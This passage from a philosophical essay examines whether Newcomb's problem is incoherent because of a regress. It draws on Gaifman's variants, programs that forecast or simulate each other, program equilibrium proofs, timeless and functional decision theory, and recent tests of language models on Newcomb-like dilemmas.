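
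Slezak (2005) also proposed an experiment. He notes that scalp electrodes can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding. A computer could use this signal to fill the opaque box or leave it empty before the person consciously chooses. In *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, Slezak (2013) argues that a simulation of the decision problem shows his analysis is correct.

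However, in the electrode set-up, nothing determines what goes into the box until the player's brain begins to act on a decision. A player who reasons their way to one-boxing could therefore help to put the million there. Two-boxers assume that it is too late to affect the contents, so they could consistently take one box in this experiment. It is also hard to see how a laboratory could stage the choice if its circumstances were "logically impossible", as Slezak called them in 1998.

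In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) defends the problem's legitimacy against Maitzen and Wilson, Slezak and Priest. He compares it to the toxin puzzle, in which someone offers a fortune to anyone who intends tonight to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin tomorrow. The money depends only on the intention, so tomorrow there will be no reason to drink. Burgess concludes that people can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. For example, while the Predictor is studying them, a player could have a reason to intend to one-box, but later have no reason to do it. This could explain why both one-boxing and two-boxing are attractive, but it doesn't by itself stop the regress.

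### The Gaifman–Koons puzzle

Zhanglyu Li and Frank Zenker doubt that declaring Newcomb's problem ill-formed gets rid of the difficulty. In *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma*, a paper summarized in ICFO's *New publication in Synthese*, they point to a puzzle that Haim Gaifman published in 1983 and Robert Koons took up in 1992. Adam is about to play checkers for $100, and his opponent promises him another $1,000 if he behaves irrationally during the game. If Adam loses on purpose, he gives up $100 to gain $1,000, which is rational, so he gets no bonus. Playing to win now seems irrational, but if he does it to earn the bonus, it becomes rational too.

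Li and Zenker say that this puzzle has no far-fetched Predictor and no obvious regress, yet the dilemma remains. But by Maitzen and Wilson's standards, there is a regress. They would ask in which circumstances Adam has to behave irrationally. The answer is a game in which he believes that he will get a bonus for behaving irrationally, and the same question then applies to "behaving irrationally" in that answer. So the puzzle doesn't show that a dilemma can survive without the regress that Maitzen and Wilson object to.

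In 1999 Gaifman argued that a close variant of the puzzle is cyclic. In it, Adam can take one or two boxes, each holding $10, and he will get a $100 bonus if he chooses irrationally. Because the bonus depends on how Adam chooses, Gaifman excludes it from Adam's reasoning and concludes that Adam should take the $20. He likewise excluded the player's own choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he makes an exception only for choices meant as a signal to someone else.

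Gaifman says that the bonus condition is meaningless within Adam's own deliberation, which may seem to support Maitzen and Wilson. But he also says that, unlike the Liar, it has truth-conditions. Once Adam has chosen, an observer can check whether he went against his own view of what was best and so earned the bonus.

Gaifman treats forecasts in the same way. In one example, Eve is about to lend a friend $1,000. Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predicting what people do, warns her against it but predicts that she will do it anyway. If Eve takes the advice, she makes Cassandra's prediction false, which damages the record that gave her a reason to listen. Gaifman says Eve should ignore the prediction about herself when deciding. Both of them still understand it, and anyone can check later whether it came true. The Predictor's forecast is just as easy to check, so even if a player should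 leave it out of their reasoning, it doesn't follow that they can't understand it.

Li and Zenker instead think that the original description of Newcomb's problem leaves out causal information, so one-boxers and two-boxers fill in different probabilities and end up solving different problems. On their account, two-boxers treat the choice and the forecast as statistically independent. But two-boxers can accept that the forecast and the choice nearly always match, as smoking and cancer go together in the gene story, and still take both boxes.

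### Newcomb's problem without a Predictor

Four years before Maitzen and Wilson's paper appeared, Gaifman had already called the Predictor "an obvious but redundant cycle". He thought the story misleading because it offers people a prediction of their own choice as a reason for making it. In his version, Eve's payoff depends on whether some past event, *E*, took place:

| | *E* happened | *E* did not happen |
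|---|---|---|
| **Eve chooses B1** | 1,000 | 0 |
| **Eve chooses B2** | 1,001 | 1 |

Eve can't influence *E* and doesn't know whether it happened. But she has played many times and watched other people play, and *E* had nearly always happened when the player chose B1 and almost never when the player chose B2. This evidence favors B1, but B2 pays 1 more whether or not *E* happened, so the original conflict arises even though nobody predicts anything.

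Gaifman favors choosing B1 because people who choose it keep getting rich, and Eve can join them by choosing it too. He imagines a real game with prizes of $10,000 and $10,010, small enough to allow tens of thousands of rounds without causing inflation, and predicts that he and many people he knows would soon switch to B1. A causal decision theorist would still choose B2, because Eve can't influence the past, however long the record is.

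Eve expects her choice to match *E* because of the record, so this version also answers Maitzen and Wilson's complaint that, without the story of the Predictor, the player's beliefs would need some other motivation. They could still ask in what circumstances the earlier players chose. Those players had seen the rounds before theirs, whose players had seen still earlier rounds. Some of the first players would have had to choose B1 on a whim, since they had no record to give them a reason. But the very first player had no earlier rounds to think about, so the answer ends there.

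## Does the argument apply to agents that are computer programs?

Maitzen and Wilson don't discuss artificial intelligence, and nobody seems to have published an application of their argument to computer programs. But they say the regress affects every genuine version of Newcomb's problem, whatever the basis of the forecast. That should include versions in which the player is a program and the Predictor forecasts its choice by running it. These versions are a good test of the argument because a program's circumstances consist of its code and input, which people can write out in full.

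### A program that reads about its own forecast

Suppose that a program receives the following text and nothing else:

> There are two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000. The Predictor has already run your program on this same text. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if your program printed "one" and left it empty if your program printed "both". Print "one" to take only the opaque box, or "both" to take both boxes.

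Suppose also that the program always prints the same thing when it gets the same text. The Predictor copies the program, runs the copy on the text, and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. Then the program's real run begins.

A one-boxing program prints "one" in the Predictor's test run, so the Predictor puts the million in the box. The program prints "one" again in the real run, and its owner collects $1,000,000. A two-boxing program prints "both" in the test run, so the Predictor leaves the box empty. The program prints "both" again in the real run, and its owner collects $1,000. Either way, the game consists of two short runs, and both finish. Making the Predictor fallible is also easy. If it reverses its forecast at random one time in a hundred, each kind of program earns on average what human players who make the same choice earn with a 99% reliable Predictor.

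Maitzen and Wilson would ask in which circumstances the Predictor expects the program to print "one". The answer is "when it runs on this text", and the text is five sentences long. The text refers to itself, as the definition of *S* did, but nobody has to keep replacing the words "this same text" with what they refer to. The Predictor only has to copy the text, and the self-reference doesn't make that harder.

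The program can also work out the payoffs without making that replacement and then apply either decision theory to them. Maitzen and Wilson could deny that a program understands anything, but a human programmer can work out from the same five sentences what each program would earn.

The example's text is false during the test run, because the Predictor hasn't run the program before. A program that takes this into account can't tell whether its output will decide what goes into the box. Suppose it treats the two runs as equally likely and aims to earn its owner as much as possible. Printing "one" instead of "both" gains $1,000,000 if this is the test run and loses $1,000 if it is the real one, for an average gain of $499,500. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that nearly perfect forecasts of human choices would also require simulating the player's thoughts, and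 that causal decision theory would then recommend one-boxing.

Neal acknowledges that some people may think such a case violates the conditions of Newcomb's problem. But he also describes Predictors that simulate nobody and rely on present-day technology and ordinary statistical patterns. These are still accurate enough for evidential and causal decision theory to imply different choices, and in those cases he recommends taking both boxes.

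### Rewards that depend on the agent's policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) describe the same structure mathematically in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In the usual model, the reward depends on the state of the environment and the action. Bell and colleagues let it also depend on the agent's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which the agent chooses each action in each state. They think such dependence is common. For example, human drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car because they know that cars of that type rarely take risks.

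In their version of Newcomb's problem there is only one state, so the policy is a single number, *p*, the probability of one-boxing. The opaque box holds 10 with probability *p* and is otherwise empty, and the transparent box holds 5. The expected rewards are:

- One-boxing: 10*p*
- Two-boxing: 10*p* + 5
- The policy as a whole: *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*

Under any fixed policy, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. But an agent that always two-boxes earns 5, while one that always one-boxes earns 10, so the best policy is to always one-box. The old arguments for two-boxing and one-boxing both still apply, but the circularity is gone because the environment takes *p* as an input. It can estimate *p* by running the agent's code many times.

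Bell and colleagues then prove that if a standard learning program keeps trying every action and its policy settles down, the final policy must be "strongly ratifiable", which means that it only takes actions that are best given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to two-box every time, so the program can't settle on the policy that would earn it 10. If it stopped trying two-boxing early enough, it could keep one-boxing, because it would never learn that two-boxing earns more.

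This model doesn't answer Maitzen and Wilson by itself, because their regress starts from the player's beliefs about the forecast. Bell and colleagues' learners have no such beliefs, only a record of rewards. The model does show that an environment can respond to a forecast of the agent's choice without inconsistency. In the five-sentence text, the player also gets the information needed to form a belief about the forecast.

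*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains an example that looks even more paradoxical. After each action, the environment simulates the agent to check whether it would have taken the same action if all its earlier rewards had been zero. The agent gets +1 if so and −1 if not, so it earns rewards by ignoring them. Yet the environment only has to run the agent on an altered history of finite length and compare two actions.

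### Programs that simulate each other

A regress can stop the game if the player tries to forecast the Predictor. Suppose the player is a program that runs the Predictor's code to find out what is in the opaque box. The Predictor runs the program, which runs the Predictor, and so on. Neither ever produces an output, so the Predictor never decides whether to fill the box and the real run of the program never begins.

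In his forum post *Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why Newcomb's problem normally avoids the regress he found in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Newcomb's problem specifies what the Predictor will do for each choice it might forecast, so its action depends only on the player's choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the regress arises because each player's decision can depend on how the other's depends on it. He uses symmetry to settle that game when the players are alike, but he wrote that he knew no general solution for agents with different options who all want to respond to one another in this way.

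Computer scientists have since studied the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. One obvious strategy is to run the opponent and copy what it does, but two programs that do this to each other never halt. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that cooperates with some small probability, ε, without looking at its opponent, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies what it does.

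When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance of ε of being the last. The last simulated program cooperates, the program simulating it copies the cooperation, and so on up to the real players, who both cooperate. If ε is 1%, the chain contains 99 simulations on average, and the probability that it goes on forever is zero. The drawback is that the program also cooperates 1% of the time with an opponent that always defects.

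This works less well with more players. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that in a three-player game each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. They avoid this problem by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that limits how deep the simulations can go.

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do instead of running it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots don't get stuck waiting for proofs about each other. According to the theorem, if a formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some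 statement S, it can also prove S.

Let *C* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. The argument then has three steps:

1. If *C* is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes *C* true. One can prove this much just by inspecting FairBot's code.
2. By Löb's theorem, *C* is therefore provable.
3. Both FairBots find a proof of *C*, and both cooperate.

Mutual defection would also have been consistent, but FairBot cooperates with itself because it looks for a proof of cooperation. Barasz and colleagues add that a version limited to proofs of a fixed maximum length will still cooperate with itself if the limit is high enough, so the search can be finite.

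They call this game analogous to Newcomb's problem, and their proof works for both. Suppose the Predictor fills the opaque box if it can prove that the player will one-box, and the player one-boxes if it can prove that the Predictor will fill the box. By the same reasoning, both proofs exist, and the player gets the million. However, stopping the regress doesn't settle which choice is rational, because a two-boxer would object that a player who has proved that the million is there should take the $1,000 too.

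Proof search also has practical limits. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output, whereas anyone who has the network can run it. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld and the host, Daniel Filan, treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for agents that have good beliefs about each other.

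### Three different failures

A pair of programs that never halts fails in a different way from the one Maitzen and Wilson describe. A programmer can write such a pair in a few lines and prove that neither program will ever output anything, which would be impossible if the code had no meaning. Cooper and colleagues leave the outcome of the game undefined in these cases, but the rules are still clear. The failure also depends on what the player does, since a program that reads the text and chooses without running the Predictor avoids it. Maitzen and Wilson's regress is supposed to affect every player.

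Another program might read the forecast and print the opposite, "both" if the forecast is "one" and "one" if the forecast is "both". This program always halts, but no forecast it sees can be correct. Slezak's two statements about the demon describe a player of this kind. Newcomb's problem rules out such a player by hiding the forecast, and people have to understand the rules to see why showing the forecast to that player would make it wrong.

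Some games have a stable forecast of the agent's policy but not of its act. In Death in Damascus, which Bell and colleagues also formalize, a traveler must be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death will go to the city where he expects to find the traveler. A traveler who is certain to pick a particular city will die. If the traveler picks at random with equal chances, Death can forecast those chances correctly and still miss half the time. One standard type of learning program never converges in this game because it always favors one city over the other, but again, nothing is wrong with the description of the game.

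### Timeless and functional decision theory

Timeless decision theory and functional decision theory are newer alternatives to the causal and evidential theories, and both recommend one-boxing. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* represents the decision-maker as a computational process whose results may appear in more than one place. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he sums up the theory as choosing as though controlling the logical output of an abstract computation. Under functional decision theory, which he later developed with Nate Soares, an agent similarly considers what would happen if the function behind its decision had a different output. In the program example, the test run and the real run are the same computation, so an agent following either theory compares a world where both runs print "one" with a world where both print "both".

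This is harder to apply to a Predictor that works from a personality profile and has no copy of the player. *Embedded Agency* (2019) mentions the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over its exact copies, but describes Newcomb-like problems as cases where the world contains several things only approximately like the agent.

Supporters of these theories use Newcomb's problem against causal decision theory, whose followers leave with $1,000. If Maitzen and Wilson were right, that argument would fail, because nobody could understand the problem. Two-boxers could no longer use the problem against evidential decision theory either. The objection would also apply to Parfit's Hitchhiker, another case in Yudkowsky's post. A driver who is very good at reading faces finds someone dying in the desert, and will take them to town only if they will pay $100 on arrival. A traveler who will see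 no reason to pay once they are safe gets left behind. The traveler knows that the driver is predicting whether they will pay, so Maitzen and Wilson could ask "pay in which circumstances?" and start the regress again.

If the 2003 argument fails, as the program example suggests, one-boxing still needs a defense. Causal decision theorists can agree that one-boxing programs earn more. They would advise a programmer to submit one, as long as the Predictor has not yet run it, because submitting it would cause the Predictor to fill the box. But they would say their usual argument for two-boxing applies once the real run has begun.

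A defender of timeless decision theory will answer that the program can't print "both" in the real run if its copy printed "one". That is true, but comparing options always means supposing that the agent does something it won't do. Under that supposition, causal decision theorists hold the contents of the box fixed, while timeless decision theorists hold fixed the match between the two runs. The regress has no bearing on which of them is right.

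Two-boxers sometimes complain that the Predictor rewards irrationality. In the AXRP interview, Filan imagines someone who finds out which decision theory people follow and punches those who follow a particular one. The punches would not count against that theory. Oesterheld replies that most people would want the outcome to depend on what agents do and not on which theory they follow, although he doubts that this is enough to make a problem fair. Newcomb's problem meets that condition, because the Predictor rewards any program that prints "one", however the program arrived at that output.

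### Tests of language models

Researchers have begun to measure how language models respond to Newcomb-like problems. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues introduced a dataset of questions about such problems and found that more capable models tended to favor evidential decision theory. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

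Kundu and colleagues tested nine models on the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to its opponent, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers at each level. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, but its cooperation fell back to zero as similarity rose further.

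The models' written reasoning exposed a gap in the problem. Many treated the similarity score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice, which leaves open what the opponent does otherwise. With Gaifman's payoffs, a model that expects the opponent to defect in that case should cooperate when similarity is above 10%. If it expects the opponent to do the opposite of what the model does, the threshold is 55%. This is the kind of ambiguity that Levi complained about, and one more sentence in the instructions would remove it.

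These results are weak evidence that the models understand the problem. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, and three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. It is also hard to tell from the answers which one-boxing theory a model favors. Emery Cooper, who helped create the 2024 dataset, looked at 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer. Cooper thinks evidential and functional decision theory recommend the same thing on 13 of them.
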